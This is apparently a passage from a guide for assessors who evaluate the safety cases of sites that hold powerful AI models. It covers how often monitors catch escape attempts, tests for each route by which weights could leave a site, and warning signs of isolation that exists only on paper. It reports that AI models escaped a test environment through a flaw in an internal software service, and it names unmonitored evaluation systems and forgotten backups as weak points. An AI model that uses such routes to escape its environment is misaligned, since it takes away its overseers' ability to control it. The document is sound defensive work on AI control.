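An AI that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before it is caught if monitors catch 90 per cent of attempts, and a 9 per cent chance if they catch only 10 per cent. Clymer and colleagues add that an AI may learn from failures that nobody notices, which would make later attempts more dangerous. The formula also assumes that the developer stays shut down until assessors approve a new safety case. Each restart gives the AI another chance to succeed. OpenAI resumed training after its July incident, and another model reached the internet in September.

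### Evidence and tests

Nobody has good data for these estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but victims may have failed to notice or disclose thefts. The evidence behind each value is more useful than the value itself, and an assessor should try a range of values to see whether the same design still comes out best.

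| Pathway | Evidence to demand | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A list of every cable, radio and maintenance link, and the hardware limit on outgoing data | Give a red team control of the software inside and see how much of a dummy file it can send out |
| Insider | The names of everyone with access, including contractors, and logs that administrators cannot edit | Have one person attempt a task that should need two, and another try to carry out a dummy disk |
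| Theft | The location of every copy, including backups, and the kind of attacker the site can resist | Hire outsiders to break in, both physically and over the network |
| Authorised release | Written criteria, a record of everything that has left, and examples of refused requests | Mix known harmful outputs with ordinary ones and count how many the checkers approve |
| Physical damage | Quantities of fuel and batteries, a map of nearby homes, and an estimate of the risk of attack | Hold a fire and evacuation drill with local emergency services |

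The assessor should also time a full emergency stop without warning the staff, and compare the result with how long it would take to transfer a copy of the weights off the site.

Tests alone cannot prove that a disaster is very unlikely. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If the five pathways share this equally, each may contribute only 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a red team succeeds less often than that, an assessor would need about 15,000 realistic attempts with no successes. An assessor can confirm much more easily that a cable does not exist, so a simple design can be better evidence than a long record of passed tests.

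Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write a "risk case" that argues against the developer. They cite the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which had a safety case but caught fire, killing all 14 people aboard. The inquiry's author proposed risk cases so that assessors would look for failures instead of confirming that all was well. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British defence ministry considered and rejected the idea, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. Whatever the document is called, an assessor needs someone from outside the developer whose job is to find faults.

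Assessors should also review a site's safety case again when the site changes, such as when it gets a new cable or a stronger model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and similarly promised another review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinions.

### Signs that a site is isolated only on paper

One warning sign is a routine service that connects the protected computers to less protected ones. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the test environment its models escaped from in July as "highly isolated". The models could still reach an internal service for downloading approved software, and they got out by using an unknown flaw in it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit nuclear plant systems, told Booth that this connection meant the environment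 was never truly sealed. An assessor should therefore ask how the site gets its software updates.

Extra, less protected copies of sensitive data and alternative ways to log in are another sign. Nevo lists both among the weaknesses attackers can use. A developer may guard the main weights closely but leave an older backup on an ordinary server, or keep an emergency remote login that bypasses the usual approvals. The assessor should start from purchase records and network scans, since the developer's own list may leave out these copies and logins.

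Monitoring may also be weakest for untested models. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models undergoing evaluation on a separate system without monitoring by default.

A claim in a proposal's documents that the site is "secure" means little unless it specifies the kind of attacker. RAND matches five levels of protection for research methods to five levels of attacker capability, and a developer could do the same for each pathway. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) similarly calls for tying test results to a stated boundary and to the assumptions that remain. For example, if a red team tested only the network, its report is not evidence about the risk from cleaning staff.

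Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that merely confirms what its owner already believed. An assessor can check for this by asking what the developer changed because of the safety case. If the site has run for two years and added several connections, but the safety case still has its original date and lists no failed tests, the developer probably wrote it to get permission and then stopped using it.
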